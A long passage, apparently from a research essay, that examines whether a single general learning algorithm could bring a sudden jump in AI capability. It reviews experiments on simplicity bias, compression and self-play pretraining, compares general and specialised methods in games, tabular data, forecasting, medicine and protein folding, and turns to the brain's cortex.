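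By their theory, the time needed to learn a component is roughly proportional to its difficulty divided by the share of examples that need it. Models therefore tend to learn widely useful components early, unless those components are very hard. Suppose every example needs one component and only 1% need another. If the first is 1,000 times harder, it will take ten times as long to learn. The one-algorithm argument holds only if there is a similar case in research, a method that would help almost everywhere but is so hard to find that researchers discover it late.

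### Universality as a threshold

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for expecting a jump. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that a small change can make a system universal, extending its reach far beyond the change's purpose. A review on the website Fourmilab gives two examples: an alphabet can spell words that nobody has yet spoken, and positional numerals can represent any number without new symbols. In the 2008 talk *What is Computation?*, Deutsch described a universal computer as one that can perform every computation that any other physically possible object can perform.

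Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, because they can explain anything that has an explanation. The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his prediction that AI will be "achieved in a jump to universality, starting from something much less powerful". He thinks that making a chatbot better at imitating people does not bring it closer to that jump. One reader objected that brains and machines have finite memory, so no real system is universal. Another replied that people can create more memory as they need it.

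A more serious weakness of the comparison with computers, and of Hassabis's claim about Turing machines, is that a learner has to find the right program for itself. Putnam's argument rules out any threshold beyond which a machine could learn everything. Levin's search is universal for problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is so slow that its universality brought no practical jump. Tally marks can also record any whole number, but writing a million takes a million marks instead of seven digits. Positional numerals are useful largely because they are efficient, and efficiency can improve gradually.

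A practical threshold might still exist, such as a component that a learner needs in order to learn efficiently in most domains. To look for one, researchers could add components to a design one at a time, train many copies of each version with equal data and computing, and test them in unrelated domains. If adding one particular component sharply improved continuous scores in most domains and for most copies, that would be evidence of a threshold.

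They would also have to rule out trivial causes. Zhao and colleagues retrained partly reset language models on a mixture that included questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Most models scored near zero when MMLU material made up 5% of the mixture, but all 80 scored around or above random guessing when it made up more than 20%. Much of that jump came from learning to answer in the required format, which raised scores in many subjects without adding any knowledge of them.

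### From training curves to calendar time

A jump that looks sudden when plotted against data or computing may take years. Suppose the chance that a training run produces some ability rises from 10% to 90% as computing grows a hundredfold. A developer that triples its computing every year will take more than four years to cross that range. Different abilities will also appear over different ranges of computing, which spreads the overall improvement over a longer time.

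Plateaus can make progress more abrupt if they mislead researchers. Anyone who stopped training as soon as a network had memorised its examples would never have seen grokking. Researchers might similarly abandon a promising method because it looks like a failure, and the gain could then be sudden when someone later persists with it.

A better algorithm can help as soon as someone finds it, but the size of the jump depends on the gap it closes. Suppose the data needed for a task had been halving every year. Closing the gap for the binary perceptron would cut the data by a factor of about 1.2, or about three months of progress. The thousandfold saving that Zadik and colleagues achieved for d = 1,000 would equal about ten years.

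## Experiments on whether neural networks carry a broadly useful bias

Researchers have tried to measure how much real domains share regularities that a single inductive bias can exploit. Some tested neural networks on kinds of data the networks weren't designed for. Others trained networks on computer-generated sequences and tested them on text, images and sound.

### Compressing the labels of real datasets

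Almost no random list of labels can be compressed, so a compressible list must contain some regularity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, trained networks to predict the labels in real datasets, then used the networks' probabilities to store the labels in a smaller file. Storing a label takes about as many bits as the network's log loss on it. Anyone who wants to recover the labels from the inputs also needs the network, so the full cost is

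bits for the labels + bits for the compressed network + bits for the program that runs it

One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common categories. Listing the categories of its 50,000 training images directly takes 50,000 × log2 10 bits, or about 21 kilobytes. The program took about 2.5 kilobytes, so to save any space, the labels and the network had to fit into the remaining 18 or so, which they did easily. The method also worked on most of the spreadsheet-style tables the researchers tried. They had removed examples from each table until every category was equally common, so the savings did not come from some categories being more frequent than others.

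These datasets are clearly nothing like coin tosses. The results are weaker evidence that the datasets share a structure, because each one had a separately trained network. People also tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern.

### Image networks applied to tables

Convolutional networks are designed for images, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Goldblum and colleagues applied these networks to tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature, so which pixels were neighbours was arbitrary.

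The networks still predicted well, and a theorem about compressed size accounted for most of their success. If a network fits into K bits and has seen n examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

A network that fits into 1,000 bits and was trained on 50,000 examples does, at 95% confidence, at most about 8 percentage points worse on new data than on those examples. With only 1,000 examples, the limit is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful.

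So part of the bias of an image network is useful for data very unlike images. The experiment did not compare the networks with methods designed for tables, so it does not show how much accuracy they lost by being designed for images.

Like Suzuki and Wang's guarantee, the theorem limits only the difference between the two errors. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with their function on the numbers 0 to 18, which maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The rule "return the same number" fits, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 if numbers wrap round at 19. For an input of 0, the simple rule gives 0 and the cubic gives 9. Each rule belongs to a family of 361 similar rules, so a guarantee based on family size is the same for both, and the three observations are not enough to choose between the families.

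In the same way, the theorem explains why a small network that fits past flight delays should also fit future ones, but not why small networks can fit flight delays at all. That depends on how well the networks' bias matches the world, which researchers can test on one dataset after another but cannot prove.

### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8 and 15 for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, roughly as in Solomonoff induction. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

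GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, so it could have learned this preference from its training. To check whether the preference exists without training, the researchers generated sequences of two symbols with untrained, randomly initialized versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. For sequences of 100 symbols, the average complexity was 98.36 for coin tosses and about 98.00 for the untrained models. For trained models, it was between 46 and 61, depending on the model's size.

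With 100,000 sequences per model, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is far too large to be chance, but it is less than 1% of the difference that training made. The experiment supports the claim that these networks start with some preference for repetition, though almost all of the preference in the trained models came from their data.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

A preference for simplicity may accompany good predictions without causing them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests for a causal link by varying the strength of this preference while keeping the network's design the same.

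Researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and therefore 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, simple functions appeared repeatedly. The researchers measured simplicity by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, could shorten a function's list of 128 answers.

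The strength of the preference for simple functions matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each one in an ordinary network falls roughly as 2^−K. These effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 120 would together be 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

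Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a much wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. They then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The version with the weaker preference made far more mistakes on simple targets, and both versions did badly on very complex ones.

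The same change also worsened predictions on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which made the target more complex, the advantage of the stronger preference shrank.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and saw the predictions change. They also predicted roughly how complex the trained networks' answers would be by combining the untrained network's preferences with the training data. This suggests that the training procedure probably added little in these small tests. But the researchers set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why some designs generalise better than others. A new general method would have to improve on designs that already have this preference.

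Mingard and colleagues suggest that Solomonoff induction may help to explain their results. Sterkenburg objects that agreement with one compression method does not make a bias universal, because simplicity is always relative to some code. Lempel–Ziv, for instance, compresses data by finding repeated blocks, so it would miss the short program behind a random-number generator's output.

Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which makes their finding more robust but does not show that it applies more widely. Sterkenburg prefers to ask which data the bias suits. The parity tasks in the previous section show one limit, since their rules are short but networks take a long time to find them.

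### One model for small and large datasets

Practitioners usually choose a simple network when they have little data and a flexible one when they have a lot. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one model could serve both cases. They combined GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, with ViT, a large transformer for images. The combined model's output was

c × output of ViT + (1 − c) × output of GoogLeNet

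Training set the value of c, with a penalty that grew with c², so the model relied on ViT only if doing so improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories, and ImageNet is much larger than either.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
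| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combined model matched the better network on two datasets and came within about 3 points on the third. When the researchers replaced ViT with another large transformer, the combined model stayed within half a point of the better network on all three.

The combination removes the need to choose a network for each dataset, but someone still has to supply and train both networks, so it is closer to a pool of existing methods than to a new universal learner. All three tasks involve classifying photographs, so the experiment tests whether one model can handle different amounts of data, not different domains.

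### A language model that compresses images and sound

A stricter test of breadth gives a trained model a kind of data it has never seen. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) did this with Chinchilla, a text-trained language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They cut images and speech recordings into pieces of 2,048 bytes, had the model predict each piece from left to right, and used its probabilities to compress the data.

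Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of greyscale image patches to 48.0% of its original size and a gigabyte of speech to 21.0%, according to the paper's main table. (The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, a standard image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a standard audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. The training text may have included some images or recordings in encoded form, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

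The transformer design alone does not explain this result. Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers only on Wikipedia, and these made the image and speech files bigger. One with 200,000 parameters expanded the images to 194% of their original size and the speech to 147%. A larger one, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia better but did worse on images and speech. Chinchilla was far larger and was trained on a much wider range of text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of varied data.

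The result also reverses if the model counts as part of the compressed file. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which brings the total to about 14,000% of the original gigabyte. On images, the model saves 10.5% of the original size compared with PNG, so it would have to compress about 1,300 gigabytes before it paid for itself:

140 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 1,333

Whether to count the model's size depends on the question. It should count when comparing how much knowledge each compressor needs in advance, and PNG needs almost none. It also matters a great deal to a claim that the system rests on a simple, general bias. The figure that excludes the model is more relevant to a forecast about what a general system could do, because the same 140 gigabytes of Chinchilla handle text, images and speech, and anyone who already has the model can use it on a new kind of data without storing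 anything more.

PNG was also easy to beat, since its specification dates from 1997. Later work found that the approach needed changes before it suited ordinary pictures. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) points out that the comparison with PNG used greyscale images, and that treating each colour channel as a separate greyscale image has serious limitations. *LUMI* (2026) adds that a text model takes in and predicts pieces of text, so it needs an extra component to convert between text and exact pixel values.

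### Training on the outputs of random programs

If varied data can teach a network to adapt to unfamiliar patterns, the most varied data possible might teach it to adapt to almost any pattern. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate Solomonoff induction this way. They wrote random programs in a very small programming language, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. With unlimited data and a network able to represent the correct predictions, its predictions would converge on those of a mixture of all the programs within the limits.

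Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers changed the odds of choosing each instruction, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the mixture stays universal after this kind of change under mild conditions, mainly that every program still has some chance of being chosen.

Larger networks made better predictions. The largest networks matched the best possible predictions on one family of random sources for which the researchers could calculate that optimum. Large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other artificial tasks. These results did not establish that the training would help with real data.

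The networks also only approximate the ideal mixture, and a network with a small average error can still fail badly on some sequences. Li and Teng (2026) prove this by construction in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain opening a probability of one in a million. A network could match the mixture everywhere else but assign probability 1/2 to each of the 10,000 digits that follow this opening. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss, but only in one sequence per million, so the average added loss is at most 0.01 bits. Yet for a process that always starts with that opening, the network does no better than chance on those 10,000 digits, while the ideal mixture would soon learn the pattern.

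Li and Teng show that the extra error can grow in inverse proportion to the weight the mixture gives to a process, so it can double with each extra bit of complexity. The average extra error across all processes, weighted the same way, stays small. A network trained this way can therefore look nearly universal on average but fail on a rare, important problem. One remedy is to make important problems more common in the training data, which requires someone to choose them.

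### Self-play without real data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of transfer to real data. Its two transformers start from random weights and train together. One, the generator, writes short programs. A computer runs them, and the other transformer, the learner, practises predicting the bytes the programs output.

The generator is rewarded for producing programs that the learner can learn from. To score a program, the researchers calculate how its output would change the learner's weights, and compare this with how the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. The score is high if the program would push the weights strongly in the same direction. Random noise scores low because it pushes the weights in unrelated directions, and patterns the learner has already mastered score low because they hardly push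 the weights at all. If the reward depended only on difficulty, the generator could get a high reward by producing noise.

The generator soon produced programs that random sampling almost never produces. Within 512 rounds of training, it produced one that printed the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found no such program among 164 million random ones.

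They then tested the learner on web text, photographs, speech, melodies, computer code and DNA, without training it on any of them. The more computing they spent on self-play, the better it predicted. Its loss followed the curve

loss = E + A ÷ C^b

where C is the amount of computing and E is the level that the loss approaches in the long run. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the loss above E. Earlier studies that trained on real text found values between about 0.05 and 0.10. For code in the language C, self-play gave 0.116, compared with 0.17 for training on real code.

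b measures only how fast the loss approaches E, so similar values of b do not mean similar performance. Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher for self-play. A learner can pick up copying, nesting and arithmetic patterns from programs, but not the spelling of English words or the name of a capital city. They call this missing knowledge contingent information and accept that it has to come from the world. They conclude that general patterns may account for an important part of what models gain from more real data.

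Learners trained on random programs from the same language, without a generator that adapts, improved much more slowly than self-play learners. The choice of programs therefore mattered a great deal, even when every possible program was available. Learners trained on sentences from artificial grammars did better than self-play learners on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. At this small scale, the grammars gave learners a bias suited to language-like data, while self-play's more general training was more useful for other data.

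The self-play learner could also learn some new tasks from examples without any change to its weights. After enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up stored items with almost perfect accuracy. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability. Those trained on grammars were good at looking up stored items but poor at most of the other tasks.

"Zero data" describes only the training. The researchers used the learner's results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they chose the reward after trying several others. The transformer design and the programming language, which included ten ready-made shortcuts, also supplied some bias, as one would expect from Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem about learning to learn.

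### How far synthetic training carries over

Other researchers have found similar transfer with simpler methods. Cowsik and colleagues cite Bloem (2025), who trained models on sequences from repeated random computation. Larger models then predicted unseen real data better, and the training sped up later learning from real data. Cowsik and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that training on formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) helped models learn natural language. Earlier studies found that training on music or computer code could help models learn language, and that training on artificially generated pictures could help them with photographs.

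The practical value of such practice depends on how much real data it saves. Cowsik and colleagues trained a model with 24.4 million parameters on real data twice, once from random weights and once from weights produced by self-play. With self-play, training on environmental sounds levelled off after 320 million tokens (single bytes) instead of 496 million, and training on photographs after 421 million instead of 588 million. These savings of 35% and 28% exclude the computing spent on self-play, which the researchers treat as work done once for the benefit of many later models.

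By the end of training, the difference in loss between the two versions had narrowed considerably, so self-play sped up learning more than it improved the finished model. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's size. The experiment therefore does not show whether the speedup would last in a large system that has already learned most of these general patterns from real data.

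## General and specialised methods compared on the same tasks

Larger systems test generality more directly than small experiments do, because researchers often score general and specialised methods on the same task. General methods have improved relative to specialised ones in most of the fields below, but the results are hard to interpret because the methods seldom had equal data, computing and tuning.

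A method can be called "general" because one training procedure works on many tasks, even if it produces a separate, narrow model for each, or because a single model handles many tasks with one set of weights. Byrnes's forecast requires only a general training procedure that learns quickly and well.

### Games and control

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each game. Stockfish, a leading chess program, judged positions using rules its developers had written by hand. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57% counting each draw as half a win.

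The Elo scale turns such scores into ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

AlphaZero's score therefore corresponds to a lead of about 50 points, so the general method overtook the specialised program in one release, but by a fairly small margin. The computing was far from equal, since DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. Specialised programs can also copy a general method's best idea and keep their other advantages. Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own in 2020, and Stockfish has since mostly finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

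AlphaZero needed the rules of each game. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that such general methods still succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks.

AlphaZero and MuZero use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Most such methods need an expert to adjust their settings for each new domain. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot control, Atari and the building game Minecraft, without changing its settings. Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across these domains. It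 was also, to the researchers' knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks.

Dreamer trains three networks together. One predicts what will happen after each action, another estimates how good the predicted situations are, and the third chooses actions. Much of the work went into keeping training stable when domains differ in scale. A reward might be 0.1 in one game and 1,000 in another, so the networks predict a compressed version of each number x:

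sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 0.1 into about 0.095 and 1,000 into about 6.9. Small rewards hardly change, while large ones no longer overwhelm training.

Many of Dreamer's rivals had the advantage of being designed and tuned for a particular benchmark. Computing power is harder to compare, because the rivals were the best methods in the literature, each with its own computing budget. Each Dreamer agent trained on a single data-centre graphics chip.

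Dreamer became general over three versions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier account of the same work, the first version was limited to continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. The second surpassed human performance on Atari, and the third worked across many domains without adjustment. The third version added stabilising techniques, revised the network and enlarged the memory of past experience. Each version was already useful somewhere, which is evidence, at least for this method, against the premise that incomplete versions of a general method are weak.

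Another DeepMind project, *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), had a computer learn a reinforcement-learning rule from the experience of many agents. Such a rule determines how an agent changes after new experience, and researchers usually write it by hand. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the learned rule scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where a human tester scores 1, and beat earlier hand-designed rules.

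An automated search found this rule by training agents on Atari games, so its success on other games is better evidence of generality than its Atari results. The rule also worked on three unfamiliar benchmarks, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, learned from a more varied set of environments, performed even better. The hand-designed rules needed no such search, so the methods did not use equal amounts of computing in total. The results suggest that better general methods can come from more computing and more varied training, without a person finding a simple principle.

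### Tables of data

Many practical prediction problems use data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each fact about them. For years the usual method was boosted trees, which are small decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The procedure is general, but it fits a new model to each table.

TabPFN, a general model from the company Prior Labs, is a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial datasets and TabFM, a rival from Google, on hundreds of millions. Boosted trees are trained only on the table in question, so any comparison with these models reflects a large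 difference in data as well as a difference in method.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that TabPFN's row limit has risen from 1,000 in the first version to 10,000, then 100,000 and now a million. *TabArena* (June 2025), a benchmark of 51 tables, found that pretrained models for small data performed about as well as boosted trees or better.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison from outside Prior Labs, tested methods at their standard settings on 1,815 tables small enough for the second version of TabPFN. TabPFN was best on 34.5% of the tables, ordinary neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. These shares understate TabPFN's performance, because on each table it was compared with the best of several networks and the best of three kinds of boosted tree. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single method. The tables on which it came first had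 about 2,800 rows on average, compared with 6,100 for trees and 8,300 for networks.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested newer models on 142 tables of up to a million rows. Pretrained models were clearly best on half of the tables, matched the best alternative on another 20%, and clearly lost on the remaining 42. Only two features of the data independently predicted a poor result: more than 100,000 rows, and a test on groups absent from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. Pretrained models also did poorly at predicting later events from earlier ones, but this was mostly because those tables tended to be large.

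The tuning was unequal here too. The researchers tried 25 random configurations of each conventional method and combined the results, but did not tune the pretrained models. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, though the benchmark's code and data are public and TabPFN clearly lost some of the comparisons.

Three months later Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5, which had a much larger lead over boosted trees. The table gives its Elo ratings on TabArena, which can be compared only within a column.

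| Method | All 51 tables | Up to 10,000 rows | 10,000 to 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned boosted trees | 1404 | 1372 | 1600 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1579 | 1572 | 1691 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1631 | 1611 | 1788 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1866 | 1796 | 2293 |

On the larger tables, TabPFN's lead over tuned trees rose from 188 points to 693 in about four months, which raised its expected score from 75% to 98% by the formula above. These ratings depend on how often a method wins, so a small but consistent advantage can produce a large lead. Prior Labs also measures how much error could be avoided by replacing each method with the best one for each table. On the larger tables, this averaged 10.9% for the best tuned trees, 8.0% for TabPFN-3 and 2.1% for TabPFN-3.5.

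That is a sizeable step for one release, although Prior Labs ran the tests itself, on 15 tables. Other companies' models had already made part of the gain. TabFM, released in June, scored 1986 on the same tables. Prior Labs also changed several things at once, including the network's width, how it represents numbers, and the artificial tables it was trained on.

TabPFN did badly on tables with new groups or very many columns, so its designers made its artificial practice tables more like them. The new version improved on both kinds, and on tables of up to 100,000 rows it matched the best methods at predicting for new groups. When Prior Labs included larger tables, tuned neural networks still led. TabPFN adapts to a new table without human help, but people are still improving its bias by noticing where it fails.

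The newest results show the same divide. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a November report on another set of pretrained models, rates its main model at 1518 on 103 randomly split tables, where untuned boosted trees score 1000. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against the trees. The model ranks second of 42 entries on those tables but fourth on the full set of 142, which includes tests on later dates and new groups.

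### Time series

A shop that wants to forecast its sales can fit a statistical model to its own records, or give those records to a pretrained forecaster, a network that has learned from thousands of other time series and needs no further training.

The results so far conflict. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in one set of results from the public benchmark GIFT-Eval, three pretrained forecasters had lower average error than every statistical or neural model they were compared with. But *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which pretrained forecasters did no better than carefully tuned specialised models, and did worse than statistical methods on irregular series.

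Some of the disagreement may come from tuning, since a specialised method that gets little tuning is easy to beat. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) discusses another possible cause, leakage. If a forecaster's training data included the test series, or closely related series from the same dates, its score would partly reflect memorisation. The September 2026 benchmark therefore includes newly collected data.

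A general model's performance also seems to depend on the breadth of its training. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that a pretrained forecaster's skill on new series depended heavily on the domains it had trained on. Even after further training on the target data, such models were not consistently much better than far smaller dedicated ones. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that this further training consistently improved forecasts, which suggests that pretraining alone had not captured everything useful in the target data.

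No single release has settled whether general or specialised methods forecast better. Pretrained forecasters save the work of building a model for each time series, which may matter more to a shop with 10,000 products than a small difference in accuracy.

### Medicine

A medical language model is usually a general model with extra training on medical text. Comparing it with the model it came from shows how much the extra training helped, but a hospital choosing a model needs a comparison with the best general model, which often leads to a different conclusion.

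*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. On the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check, medical training raised the overall win rate of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.321 to 0.378 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.461 to 0.502 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Without medical training, the larger version's win rate was 0.140 higher than the smaller one's, about two and a half times the gain that medical training gave the smaller version.

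The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.663 on the same benchmarks, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 0.598. Baichuan M3 ranked higher on open-ended questions, coming third behind two versions of GPT-5. It also beat the general model it was built from on those questions, by 0.568 to 0.516, but scored very slightly below it on questions with checkable answers.

Results on other benchmarks are mostly similar. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to their starting points, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), a test of how well models assess medical research, several general models matched or beat the medical versions made from them. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 came first with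 39.2%, and the paper says its size and varied training probably explain its lead. A medical model with 27 billion parameters scored 5.9%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.4%.

Specialised models have scored higher than general ones on some tasks. *MEDSYN* (2026) tested diagnosis in eight specialties. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, medical models were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for commercial general models and 46.2% for open general models ten times their size. *MEDSYN* suggests that medical training teaches models links between heart recordings and physiology that they don't learn from size alone. With eight specialties compared, a lead in one could also be partly luck.

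These comparisons are weak evidence that general models have a better learning algorithm. General and specialised models use much the same kind of network and training, but the leading general models are trained with far more data and computing. Companies also update general models often, so a specialised model can lose its lead to a newer one without anyone discovering a new method. One of the medical models that Warner and colleagues tested was already slightly behind a newer, smaller general model on the checkable questions, though still ahead on the open-ended ones.

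### Protein structure

AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is the strongest case for specialisation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, biologists run a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest targets, the best team's typical score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

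AlphaFold 2 used a lot of knowledge about proteins. It compared each chain with related chains from other species, because amino acids that change together over evolution are often close together in the folded shape. Its network also repeatedly adjusted its estimates for triples of amino acids, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. But it combined these features with attention, the general mechanism central to transformers.

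Later systems relied less on some of these features. In 2022 Meta's ESMFold used a language model trained on protein sequences instead of comparing each chain with related ones. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. In 2025 Apple's SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with ordinary transformer layers, but it did not learn the task from scratch, because much of its training data consisted of shapes that earlier specialised systems had predicted. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, covers DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins. It beat narrower tools at predicting how proteins bind to such molecules, although its own range is still limited to one science.

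Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system could match the best specialists at folding both proteins and laundry, but they report no experiment that compares such a system with AlphaFold using equal data and computing. They also allow an exception for a system that develops specialised parts of its own. This is a large exception because some language models already send different inputs to different groups of weights. A single system with separate parts for proteins and laundry might do both jobs well.

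A general system can also use AlphaFold as a tool, just as it can run Stockfish to choose a chess move or fit boosted trees to a table. It has to select a suitable tool and interpret the result, but it does not have to learn protein folding itself. A new universal learner therefore also has to beat general models equipped with specialised programs.

### When tasks help or harm each other

A general model learns many tasks with shared weights, so learning one task can improve or worsen another. A simple example shows why either can happen. Suppose two clinics want to know the average of some measurement among their patients. The true averages differ by 0.2, and individual patients vary around them with a standard deviation of 1. If each clinic uses only its own n patients, the expected squared error is 1/n. If they pool their data and share one estimate, it is

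1/(2n) + 0.01

The first term is smaller because pooling doubles the number of patients, and the 0.01 is the error added by ignoring the difference between the clinics. Pooling cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.06 with 10 patients per clinic, but raises it from 0.005 to 0.0125 with 200. The two methods have equal error at 50 patients per clinic. A more flexible learner, like the two-part network in Baxter's model, could avoid most of the added error.

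Real systems show both effects. The second rule from the DeepMind project improved with more varied environments. Prior Labs trained a single network, TabPFN-3.5, to predict both categories and numbers, whereas TabPFN-3 used a separate network for each. TabPFN-3.5 was better at both tasks, and it also beat an earlier TabPFN model built for time series, even though it had no special training on time series. However, the new model was much larger than the old ones, so these results show that the tasks can share a network without serious harm, but not how much the sharing helped.

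Warner and colleagues compared two Qwen3 models and found that the one that also handles images did worse on medical text. They suggest that adding images may require more careful training. Goldfeder and colleagues describe two general ways that learning one task can interfere with another: tasks can compete for a network's limited capacity, and they can push the same weights in opposite directions. None of these comparisons of finished models measures interference properly, because that would require training the same network once on a single task and once on a mixture that includes it, with equal computing and equal data for the original task.

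The clinic example also helps to explain why pretrained models first caught up on small tables. When a task has little data, experience from other tasks is more useful, even if it fits imperfectly. As the task's own data accumulate, a specialised model needs that experience less, and a general model has to fit the details equally well to stay ahead. A general method should therefore have its largest advantage on unfamiliar tasks with few examples, and a smaller one where people have already collected plenty of data and tuned a specialised model.

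## The human brain as evidence for a single learning algorithm

The human brain is the clearest example of one system that can learn a very wide range of things. People are born with similar brains and use them to learn carpentry, chess or law. Even if human intelligence is specialised, as LeCun holds, it is broad enough to show that a general learner in Chollet's sense can exist. The one-algorithm argument also requires that such a learner have a short description and that researchers would find it more or less all at once, and the brain is much weaker evidence for these two claims.

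Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that it starts with random settings, like an untrained neural network. He thinks it accounts for most of human intelligence, with help from deeper structures such as the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. He says the cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Nobody knows how these units work. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations built on them have no practical use. Byrnes concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm exists and remains undiscovered.

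### Similar circuits across the cortex

The cortex looks uniform under a microscope. In *Brain mechanisms of vision*, Hubel and Wiesel (1979) counted about 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of its surface. Cell density changes sharply from one layer to the next but stays much the same within a layer.

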